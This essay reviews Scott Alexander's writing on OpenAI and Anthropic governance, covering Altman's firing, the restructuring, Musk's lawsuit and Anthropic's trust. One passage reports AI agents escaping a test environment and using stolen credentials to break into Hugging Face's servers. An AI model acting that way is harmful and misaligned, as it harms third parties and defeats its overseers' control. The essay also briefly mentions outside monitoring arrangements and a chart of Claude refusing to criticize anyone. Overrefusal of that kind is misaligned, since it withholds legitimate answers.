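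The next revision, in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For December 2025* (2025), drew on testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Alexander now wrote that Murati and Sutskever might have led the effort and won over the rest of the board. They had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way." According to Sutskever, the directors were inexperienced and rushed the firing. When it proved unpopular, Alexander wrote, Murati changed sides and left the directors to take most of the blame. He also reported that Toner denied Sutskever's suggestion that the merger with Anthropic had been her idea.

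Evidence at the spring 2026 trial supported much of this. Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time." At the board's request, he had written a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another," as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

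But Alexander understated the outside directors' role. Murati had no vote, and Toner and McCauley had grievances of their own. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. This did not surprise her, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and she concluded that Altman had little interest in helping it oversee him. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about how the release happened. McCauley complained of lies and resistance to oversight, and said other people at OpenAI had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty.

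Alexander may also have been unfair to Murati. She testified that she wanted Altman back because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board had not followed a process anyone could trust. She also said the problems with him continued after his return. She could have believed that Altman should go and still preferred keeping him to losing the company. That doesn't excuse her if she let the directors think they had her support, but it is a better reason than opportunism.

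Altman denied the accusations, testifying that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. In March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale, which had investigated the firing for OpenAI, found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal," according to a post on *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*. It also criticized the directors for moving quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Zilis worried that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

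According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Musk lost the case when the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed his claims. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the board was right about Altman. Several witnesses had fallen out with Altman, but they described the same habits, and Murati did so even though she had wanted him back. Their agreement makes it hard to dismiss the complaint about his honesty as an excuse invented after the firing.

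### How far it was about safety

Many people assumed at the time that the board had fired Altman for building AI too fast. In *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, Willison wrote that early reporting in *The Atlantic* "strongly supports" the view that the crisis came from a deep disagreement over commercial speed and safety research.

The testimony supports a weaker version of this. Toner said the reasons for the firing were honesty, candor and resistance to oversight, and she did not cite any particular model. Safety made those problems more urgent. McCauley said the board doubted that it had meaningful control of the business at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher." According to Reuters, Sutskever testified that Altman's behavior did not help OpenAI reach any ambitious goal, such as building AGI safely.

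The closest thing to a specific safety charge concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert on nonprofits, said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was relying on the lawyer's account and had not investigated the facts himself.

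The directors therefore seem to have been trying to replace Altman, whom they didn't trust, before OpenAI's systems became dangerous, rather than to switch off a dangerous system they had already found. One can think they were right to try to replace him and still think they handled it terribly.

### Whether effective altruists were to blame

Critics blamed effective altruism (EA) within days. Roberts (2023) quoted Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who wrote that if this was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup," the board had "torched $80B of value." ("Decel" is an insult for someone who wants to slow technology down.) The news site Semafor argued that effective altruists were better on message boards than in boardrooms. According to Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, Semafor counted three of the six directors as having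 deep ties to the movement, while Alexander counted two.

The later testimony is hard to fit into the story of an effective altruist plot. Sutskever, an OpenAI founder, started the conversation that led to the firing and wrote the case against Altman, and Murati had long complained to Sutskever. But Toner and McCauley voted to remove Altman too. Only four of the six board members did, so either woman could probably have insisted on a better explanation or a slower process by withholding her vote.

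Some Astral Codex Ten readers were unimpressed. One asked why people who thought they could prevent crises far in the future had not handled "the boardroom coup" better. The jibe is unfair, but it raises a reasonable question for a movement that asks people to trust its judgment about AI.

Wei Dai, a longtime participant in AI safety discussions, criticized the movement for nearly the opposite of what Armstrong disliked. He thought effective altruists had tried to "play politics" with Altman. They had given him money and credibility in return for a board seat, without good enough reasons to trust him, and had then mostly avoided criticizing OpenAI. Toner had even apologized for mild criticism in an academic paper. Then, in Dai's view, they attacked Altman without warning.

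This is a serious problem for the alliance Alexander recommended in 2022. Safety advocates who keep quiet to stay on good terms with a company will have trouble explaining themselves if they suddenly turn on it. Employees who had seldom heard a director complain about Altman had little reason to believe his dishonesty was an emergency.

In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (January 2024), Alexander called the affair effective altruism's "second biggest disaster," after FTX, and argued that people had drawn opposite lessons from the two. After FTX, critics told effective altruists to call out a deceptive chief executive early, even without proof, to want strong boards, and to say nothing in a scandal until they had a good lawyer. After OpenAI, critics told them not to accuse a chief executive without proof, that strong boards were dangerous, and that they must tell their side at once.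 He concluded that people should change their minds only a little after any single event, however dramatic.

A commenter who shared the essay's general point called this part an "annoying strawman" of the criticism. The lessons do conflict less than Alexander suggests. Nobody in his circle had evidence of the fraud at FTX, whereas OpenAI's board had 52 pages accusing Altman of dishonesty and showed the employees none of it. The board may have had legal reasons to keep the document private, or sources to protect. But preparing the evidence, and deciding beforehand how much of it can be published, is good advice after either disaster.

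### What the board could stop

Less than two months before the firing, the journalist Casey Newton asked Toner on stage whether she would really stop OpenAI's work on AGI if she had to. He recalled in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* that she avoided the question.

On paper, she and her colleagues were unusually powerful. Altman owned no shares in OpenAI, so a simple board vote could remove him. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023) pointed out that Meta could not do the same to Mark Zuckerberg. The vote was valid, and no court overturned it. The board reversed it because the company was about to lose nearly all its staff.

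Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, told DailyAI that the board formally held the power, but that much of it seemed to lie with Altman, the employees and Microsoft. Besides loyalty, the employees had a financial motive, since many owned a share of a business worth tens of billions of dollars. Microsoft gave them somewhere else to work. Nadella testified that he had wanted to "hang on to the band" and keep Altman and Brockman from starting a company or joining a competitor, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

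While Altman was still out, Nadella said in an interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them." Zilis took this to mean that Microsoft had complete control of OpenAI and found it "terrifying." Nadella explained that he was talking about technology, and that Microsoft would still have had a stake in the AI under development if OpenAI had collapsed. Even on his milder account, the directors could have destroyed OpenAI without stopping its work, because most of the same people would have continued it at Microsoft, where the nonprofit board had no vote.

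Microsoft also had a say in choosing the new board. In text messages from that November, its executives and Altman discussed candidates. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, responded to the name of Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud, with a "strong, strong no." Nadella objected to her and another candidate because of their ties to competitors. He testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion, and according to GeekWire, he said the board could have ignored it. That may be true, but the directors had just watched a board lose to Microsoft and the staff, so they were not in a strong position to ignore either.

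Alexander's hope for the new board only partly came true. By May 2026 the nonprofit board had eight members. Zico Kolter chaired a safety committee, and the other seven, including Altman, also sat on the board of the for-profit company. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

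The directors made so many mistakes that it is hard to know how a competent board would have done. If they had warned Microsoft, shown employees some of Sutskever's evidence and secured Murati's public support, they might have kept Altman out. But that would only have replaced the chief executive of a company that went on building AI. To stop the work itself, a board would have to persuade employees to give up the project they had joined to work on, and much of the value of their shares, while a competitor offered to let them continue.

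## Whether OpenAI kept its promises

Alexander's reminder to check on OpenAI's promises came due on March 1, 2024, about three months after Altman returned as chief executive. In the Astral Codex Ten essay containing the reminder, he had written that public opinion could enforce some of the promises and courts might enforce others. Some promises were firmer than others. The Charter's clause about helping a safer competitor was a written commitment, and nonprofit control was part of OpenAI's legal structure. Altman had said that independent audits were important before new releases and that OpenAI would say more about them later in 2023. He had said only that the leading developers might need to agree at some point to limit the growth of compute.

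### The Charter clause and compute

OpenAI has never publicly used the Charter clause. The clause survived the company's 2025 restructuring, according to Not for Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring. It might have applied in early 2026, when most insiders thought Anthropic had pulled ahead in AI agents. But the clause typically requires that the competitor have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Even Alexander, who expects AGI fairly soon, gave it only a 25 percent chance by 2027, so OpenAI could reasonably say that Anthropic did not meet the condition.

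A close race makes the clause even harder to apply. If "success" means building AGI first, two evenly matched companies each have at most a 50 percent chance, and neither has to help the other. If it means building AGI at all, both could pass the threshold at the same time, and OpenAI would have to decide whether its competitor was really ahead. Alexander had asked OpenAI to settle such questions in advance, but the Charter leaves them to "case-by-case agreements," which the companies would have to negotiate when they had the most to lose.

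The leading developers have not agreed to limit compute either. OpenAI could not have made such an agreement alone, so it has not broken a promise, but it has been buying computing power as fast as it can pay for it. In October 2025 it committed to spend another $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud service, Converge Digest reported. OpenAI could still accept a limit, because Altman was talking about the compute used to create new models, and the company could use the rest to serve customers. But spending that much gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep improving its products.

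### The safety team and the exit agreements

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team working on aligning superintelligence 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. In *Links for May 2024*, Alexander reported that the safety team had quit "en masse in protest," seemingly in part because Altman had not given it even "a fraction of that amount." One member described trust in Altman "collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one." Alexander noted that this was the second such departure. The first was presumably the one that led to Anthropic.

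The reporting Alexander relied on is a little less dramatic. Fortune (2024) described a series of exits over several months. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team together, resigned shortly after one another in May. Daniel Kokotajlo had left in April and William Saunders earlier in the year, while OpenAI had reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running log of the news, quotes TechCrunch's report that the company "often denied" the team's requests for compute, which kept the team from doing its work. This claim came from one person on the team and is weaker than Alexander's.

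Alexander also described the pledge as 20 percent of the company's compute, which makes it sound larger than it was. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled, 20 percent of the original amount would be only 5 percent of the new total. The team did not last long enough to receive the compute. Less than a year into the four-year pledge, OpenAI confirmed to Wired that the team no longer existed, according to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*. The pledge was more precise than anything in Altman's 2023 statement, as Alexander had wanted, but outsiders could not check it because only OpenAI knew how much compute it had and who was using it.

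The same month, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that the company's exit agreements forbade departing employees to criticize OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed was a violation. Willison (2024) quoted the passage explaining that employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

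So the fact that few former employees complained about OpenAI before May 2024 was poor evidence that they were satisfied with it. Not all of them were bound (Cullen O'Keefe said he was not), but a reader couldn't tell who was silent by choice.

Altman replied that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company told Piper it would not do so in the future to people who refused to sign. Altman also invited former employees worried about their agreements to contact him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained in *OpenAI* that this private offer was the only fix so far. Alexander thought OpenAI had "sort of" promised to stop, but in words that left it some room to change its mind.

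Altman's defense is probably true, since nobody named an employee who had lost equity, but a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out. His claim that he didn't know is harder to accept, because Piper soon found his signature on the relevant documents, though chief executives do sign things they haven't read closely.

That month, the actress Scarlett Johansson suggested that OpenAI had copied her voice for ChatGPT after she refused to lend it. Alexander found the evidence ambiguous and gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, reasoning that there were enough other reasons to be angry with the company that "we might as well give them this one."

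### The price of the nonprofit

By March 2025, when Alexander published *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, Altman wanted to change the structure that had allowed a nonprofit board to fire him. That structure also capped investors' returns from OpenAI's for-profit arm at a hundred times what they put in, so someone who invested $1 million could receive at most $100 million. If the stake grew to $1 billion, the other $900 million would go to the nonprofit.

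The cap makes no difference until an investment has grown a hundredfold, so the promise concerned a future in which AI makes its owners extremely rich. In an earlier post collected on *Altman*, Alexander guessed that the plan was to pay investors a tiny part of the world's wealth and distribute the rest as a basic income. He had doubts about AI companies in general, but thought this was "about as socially responsible as you can get" for one.

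Investors liked the structure less because the directors had a legal duty to put humanity ahead of shareholders. Alexander called this duty a "fig leaf" now that Altman's allies filled the board, but he thought it still made investors nervous. Some had recently invested on the condition that the structure change.

A charity may not sell its assets for less than they are worth, so Altman needed a way to pay for OpenAI. Alexander expected him to start a new company and use its shares to buy OpenAI from the nonprofit. The shares would be worth something only because the company was about to own OpenAI. Alexander thought this sounded like a perpetual motion machine until he worked through an example.

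Suppose OpenAI is worth $30 billion under the nonprofit because of its awkward governance, but would be worth $100 billion outside it. The new company offers the nonprofit 40 percent of its shares. Once the sale goes through, those shares are worth $40 billion, so the nonprofit gains $10 billion. The owners of the other 60 percent gain $60 billion without contributing any assets. Both gains come from the $70 billion increase in OpenAI's value.

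The table shows what happens if the offer changes.

| Share of the new company that the nonprofit receives | Nonprofit's gain | Everyone else's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0 | $70 billion |
| 40% (Alexander's example) | $10 billion | $60 billion |
| 65% | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| 100% | $70 billion | $0 |

Any offer above 30 percent makes the nonprofit richer, so an offer can satisfy the rule against selling too cheaply and still give the nonprofit only a seventh of the gain. If the sale did not make OpenAI more valuable, the only fair offer would be 100 percent, and a buyer would have no reason to make it.

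The example treats the $70 billion as new wealth, and some of it might be, since a company that can raise money easily is worth more. But removing a cap on investors' profits also makes their shares more valuable. That part of the increase is money the nonprofit might have received later, so the nonprofit should not count it as a gain.

Altman had floated a price of $40 billion, which most observers thought was too low. Investors had recently valued OpenAI at $157 billion, on the condition that it leave the nonprofit. Musk then offered $97.4 billion and guaranteed that the nonprofit would keep a controlling share. Alexander repeated a rumor that Musk expected the board to refuse and wanted the directors to look dishonest if they later accepted Altman's $40 billion. Alexander suggested the directors could reply that keeping Musk away from "the control panel for the machine god" was worth losing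 $57 billion.

Alexander also argued that the nonprofit perhaps should not sell at any price. Its mission was to create AI in a way that benefits humanity, not to do good works in general. Forty billion dollars would pay for a lot of health care, education, or AI safety research, but funding even AI-related causes seemed to him much further from the mission than owning OpenAI and building the AI. A foundation with a large endowment could not delay a dangerous model unless it still controlled the company.

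The nonprofit tried to use its control in November 2023 and failed within five days. If that control was worth little in practice, a charity might do more good with the money from selling it. But outsiders could fix weak control by demanding stronger rules or independent directors, which they could not do after a sale.

Alexander wasn't sure any of this would matter if OpenAI built superintelligence, since he doubted such a company would keep obeying the attorney general of California. If it did obey, the exact percentage could decide how much of the world's wealth went to a charity and how much to "a caste of mega-plutocrats." For people worried about AI, he saw a disadvantage in that a restructured OpenAI could raise more money and go faster, and an advantage in that the nonprofit might have to become a real charity, which with luck would fund safety work.

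### What the foundation kept

Some of OpenAI's opponents turned to the California legislature, where a legislator proposed a bill to ban the restructuring. The legislator apparently backed off after a warning that the bill might hurt other companies. Alexander reported in the spring of 2025 that the legislature had then replaced the bill's entire text with language about airplane loans. OpenAI still had to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

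In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles. Bonta had already heard from Meta in December 2024 and from a coalition of 25 charities in late January. Meta and Musk both competed with OpenAI, so the company could plausibly say that some of its critics had other motives.

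The attorneys general changed the plan. OpenAI had proposed an ordinary public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose) and a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms that the nonprofit would have stopped overseeing the business under that proposal. Under the final plan of October 28, 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the arrangement as an agreement with the state.

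According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. It owns 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft has roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors have the remaining 47 percent. In March Alexander had heard a rumor that the nonprofit would keep a controlling interest but could not find a credible source for it. The rumor was right about control but not about majority ownership.

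As a share of OpenAI's value, the price barely changed. Altman's $40 billion was about 25.5 percent of the $157 billion valuation, and the foundation ended up with 26 percent. The dollar amount tripled because OpenAI's value had tripled. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since OpenAI had raised more money in between, but the critics clearly won more on control than on price. That is close to what one would recommend based on Alexander's second argument.

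OpenAI has removed the profit cap. All shareholders now own ordinary stock, so an investor whose $1 million becomes $1 billion keeps all of it. To make up for this, the foundation holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, OpenAI would then be worth more than $5 trillion. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but does not say how many shares the foundation could receive, so it is impossible to tell how much of the foundation's old claim the warrant replaces.

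In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor (2025), argued that the foundation now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives, and that it will own more as the business grows. The foundation plans to start by spending $25 billion on curing diseases and on "AI resilience," meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks. This is a reasonable defense of giving up the cap, because the new stake can pay for research now, while the old claim might have been worth almost everything or nothing, depending on whether OpenAI grew enormously. Part of the money may also go to the kind of work Alexander had hoped for.

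The attorneys general added some supervision. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* lists their conditions:

- The foundation's directors report to them twice a year on progress toward the mission, and senior people at the company report every quarter.
- OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice before it restricts the foundation's powers.
- They can go to court if there is a dispute.

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped organize the opposition, saw two further benefits: the company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release.

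According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit had fired Altman two years earlier, which is some evidence against this claim. But the attempt to remove him failed, and most of the directors behind it then left, so the episode supports Weissman's view more than it weakens it.

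He is also right to worry about who sits on the boards. Seven of the foundation's eight directors are also on the company's board, so if the foundation thought the company's directors were behaving badly, it would mostly have to replace its own members. OpenAI agreed to move a second director off the company's board within a year, but a large majority of the foundation's directors would still sit on both boards. The company did not respond when CalMatters asked how it would protect the foundation's independence.

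The nonprofit therefore still has legal control of the company, as OpenAI promised, largely because two state officials insisted on it. It is hard to know whether that control would survive a serious disagreement between the foundation and the company, because they are unlikely to have one while the same people run both.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk tried to enforce the original mission in court. Alexander says Musk had given OpenAI $44 million, while Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) puts the figure at $38 million. Musk argued that Altman and Greg Brockman had accepted the money for a charity and used it to build a business.

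In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block the restructuring before a trial. Alexander warned readers not to conclude that Musk had lost. As he understood it, she had said Musk could sue only if he had meant to restrict how OpenAI used his donation, but that if he had, his case looked strong. He reported that the podcaster Rob Wiblin gave Musk a 45 percent chance of winning.

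At the trial in the spring of 2026, Musk's lawyers said that OpenAI had turned the nonprofit into a "shell" by moving its staff and intellectual property into the business. They also said that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety after Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had donated without conditions, had supported a for-profit arm, and was now trying to hurt a competitor of his company xAI. They argued that the restructuring was necessary to keep up with Google DeepMind.

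On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide who was right. Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed with the finding. Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit was three years. Musk had asked the court to direct up to $150 billion to the foundation, remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs, and break up the for-profit company. The Decoder reported that he announced an appeal, writing that the only question was "WHEN they did it." He may have trouble winning it, because the judge said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

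Musk's motives have no bearing on whether OpenAI kept its promises to its donors, even if his lawsuit was hypocritical, as OpenAI's lawyers said. The verdict shows how hard it is for a donor to enforce this kind of promise. OpenAI moved away from its original form in small steps over several years, so a donor who sued after the first step would have had little to complain about, while one who waited until the change was obvious might have missed the deadline to sue. Of the people who might have held OpenAI to its mission in court, only the attorneys general achieved much, and they did it by negotiating.

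### Outside auditors and the dismissals of 2026

In 2023 Alexander guessed that Altman's remark about independent audits referred to ARC Evals, a new project to test whether AI models were dangerous. ARC Evals later became METR, and in 2026 OpenAI asked it to investigate a serious accident. A group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI disclosed the accident in July, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

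On October 9 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but gave no details.

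Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter also said that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made people afraid to disagree openly, and it urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

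Outsiders can't tell who is right. An employee who shares confidential information with an auditor for good reasons may still break a reasonable rule, and the company may enforce that rule because it dislikes what the auditor learned. The three described their dismissals publicly right away, whereas many of those who left in 2024 had to choose between speaking and keeping their equity.

OpenAI did bring in outside monitors the next month. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each organization works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

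This is the closest OpenAI has come to the audits Altman described in 2023. It goes further in one respect, because assessors working inside a company can see more than those who receive a finished model. But Altman wrote about audits before each new release, and assessors working within a negotiated scope may not examine every system in time. A company that can ask for delays can also keep bad news from the public until after a launch.

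The new assessors will also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. Researchers who think a careless message to METR could get them fired will probably say less. OpenAI can fairly answer that no company would let assessors in if its staff could pass them anything they liked. It could reassure its remaining researchers by explaining which rule the three broke and whether the information went to anyone other than METR.

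## Alexander's view of Anthropic from 2022 to 2025

In August 2022, in the essay that argued for staying on good terms with the AI companies, Alexander wrote that well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had "already pivoted to building the Torment Nexus," but that it was "probably only a matter of time." The Torment Nexus comes from an internet joke about a company that proudly builds what a science-fiction novel warned against. Three years later, in a book review, he listed "helping responsible companies like Anthropic stay in the race" among the things he and most people in AI safety wanted to do for now.

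Both of those lines come from essays. Much of what he wrote about the company between those essays is a sentence or two in a link post. The index page *Anthropic* collects the passages in order, and a companion page, *Claude*, helps date them.

### Early doubts

When Alexander made his forecast, Anthropic had been holding back a working version of Claude for some months, though nothing in the essay suggests that he knew. By the following spring, it was releasing Claude to customers. If he only meant that Anthropic would end up building and selling frontier models like other AI companies, he was right within a year. But his joke implies the worse outcome that the company would forget why it was founded, and he gave no date or test for that.

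Alexander next commented on Anthropic in an item in *Links For May 2023*, after the company published the "constitution," the written principles it used to train Claude. He respected the company's openness and said he didn't want to punish it for making its priorities visible, but he found some of the choices "dystopian-sounding and potentially really scary if scaled up." His examples were instructions to choose the response with "fewer microaggressions," or the one least likely to offend people from poorer and less capitalistic countries.

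Alexander objected mainly to the word "least." If someone asks Claude why a poor country's economy collapsed, it can give a frank answer while trying to avoid needless insults. But if it always picks the answer least likely to offend, it will give a vague one, because a vaguer answer is nearly always available. In early 2025 Alexander linked to a chart on which Claude 3.5 refused to criticize anyone, the kind of failure he had worried about. The chart can't show that the constitution caused it, and he noted that the next version, Claude 3.7, was much better.

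In *Links For August 2023*, Alexander recommended a Vox article about Anthropic but quibbled that nobody had yet seen how safety-focused or altruistic any AI company could be "while continuing to be an AI company." He granted that this was a matter of degree and that the degree seemed "pretty high" for Anthropic. This is friendlier than the Torment Nexus line, but the doubt applies to Anthropic as much as to any other AI company.

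### The Amazon prediction

When Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, people in AI safety worried that Amazon would be strong enough to override Anthropic's culture. Alexander guessed in that month's link post that it wouldn't be. He thought Google had done this to DeepMind but Microsoft hadn't done it to OpenAI, and that Anthropic had enough bargaining power to hold out for a good deal.

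The OpenAI comparison looked much worse two months later, when Microsoft helped to defeat OpenAI's board without having a single vote on it.

On formal control, though, Alexander's guess has held up well. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Amazon and Google hold a class of stock that carries no votes except where the law requires them, so neither can use it to choose a director. They may have other kinds of influence. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and with needs that large, Anthropic has to care what its suppliers think. Alexander never said what steamrolling a culture would look like, so that half of his prediction is hard to judge.

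The greater commercial pressure on Anthropic may have come from its rising valuation rather than from Amazon. In the next item of the same link post, Alexander estimated whether FTX's stake in Anthropic could pay off FTX's debts. Assuming that Amazon's $4 billion bought 49 percent, he valued Anthropic at about $8 billion. In October 2026, the expected valuation was $1.5 trillion, nearly 190 times as much, according to a Reuters story cited in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Stopping has therefore become far more expensive for all its shareholders.

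### Anthropic as an achievement

In November 2023, fifteen months after the Torment Nexus line, Alexander wrote an essay defending effective altruism after the OpenAI firing and listed Anthropic among the movement's accomplishments. He wrote that effective altruists had helped to found the company and still had "majority control" of it. A footnote explained that a board of trustees, most of them effective altruists, controlled Anthropic.

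That was premature. The trustees make up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who can choose some of Anthropic's directors. A month earlier, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) had explained that the trust would at first choose one of five directors and eventually choose three. Effective altruists may have had plenty of influence through the founders and early investors, but the trust did not yet give them a majority. The essay also treats control of an AI company as good in itself, while anyone who thinks Anthropic's founders sped up the race would count it as a harm.

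In 2024 Alexander could judge Anthropic by its response to SB 1047, a California bill to make developers of the largest models test whether those models could cause mass casualties or similar disasters. He supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic, he wrote in an essay on the campaign, "dithered" and came out in favor after legislators took its feedback into account. So Anthropic did better than OpenAI by his standards, though he did not describe it as brave.

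Alexander remained unsure about Anthropic's legal structure. In an essay from the winter of 2024–25 on inequality after AI, he wrote that Anthropic had "some kind of confusing public benefit status with unclear ability to really bind them." He thought it very likely that the companies' arrangements were bad. If so, he wanted to push them back toward something like OpenAI's structure around 2020.

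### How the trust should work

Alexander gave his fullest account of the trust in March 2025, in a short section at the end of *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*. Investors filled two of Anthropic's five board seats in the usual way, and the trust's five members filled the other three. The trustees chose their own successors, so investors could not fill the trust with their allies.

The trustees can't give orders to anyone at Anthropic. To stop the company from releasing a model they thought was dangerous, they would first have to find out about it, then persuade the directors they had appointed or replace them. Those directors would have to outvote the others, and the board would have to overrule or fire the chief executive, with each step taking time.

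According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the reason for this arrangement is that a company's decisions can hurt people who have no contract with it. Customers and suppliers can bargain for better terms, but the general public can't. The directors of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic may consider the public's interests, but ordinarily only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. The trust is meant to give most of the directors someone besides shareholders to answer to. Anthropic expected it to stay out of everyday business and concentrate on extreme risks, for example by making sure that managers have reason to test future models carefully rather than rush to be first.

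By March 2025, some of the trust's original trustees had taken government jobs and resigned to avoid conflicts of interest. Alexander's source close to Anthropic said that most of the suitable replacements had conflicts too. The three remaining trustees had excellent records in philanthropy but no particular connection to AI. They also seemed late in appointing directors, and Alexander wrote that "we don't know why."

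Alexander nevertheless told readers that the trustees could use their three directors to overrule everyone else "at any time," but they couldn't do that with directors they hadn't appointed.

### Whether shareholders can overrule it

Alexander also summarized an argument by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman pointed out that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not published how large the supermajority had to be. A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough of the company to do it. They might never need to, because trustees who know that shareholders can abolish their powers may avoid doing anything shareholders dislike.

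The missing number could determine whether shareholders who care mainly about safety can stop the others from overriding the trust. If, hypothetically, they owned 30 percent of the shares, they could block an override that required 75 percent but not one that required two thirds.

Stein-Perlman suspected Anthropic was keeping the details private because they would look bad. He didn't insist that the trust be all-powerful, and accepted that somebody might need to step in if it collapsed or abused its position. He wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least the percentages. One reader thought even this might not reveal much, since most governance structures work poorly in extreme cases and outsiders can rarely tell in advance.

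Anthropic's explanation for the override is reasonable: it calls the trust an experiment and says it needed a "failsafe" in case the design was wrong. The required supermajority also rises as the trust gains power. Alexander reported a similar defense from the company's supporters, who said that many shareholders cared about AI safety and were unlikely to overrule the trust over something trivial. That was more reassuring when the company was small, since each funding round brings in investors who may care less about safety.

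Some people consider the override an advantage. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that rates Anthropic's governance model above OpenAI's and identifies the investors' power to end the trust as the key difference. The case for this is easier to see after November 2023, when Microsoft and OpenAI's employees overruled the company's board in five days, even though its investors had no legal way to do so.

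### After the share listing

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on November 19, 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the trust can now appoint and remove four of seven directors. The seven founders control the election of the other three. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed for the listing, divides the votes among five classes of stock:

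| Class | Who holds it | What its holders can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Four of the seven directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including the other three directors |
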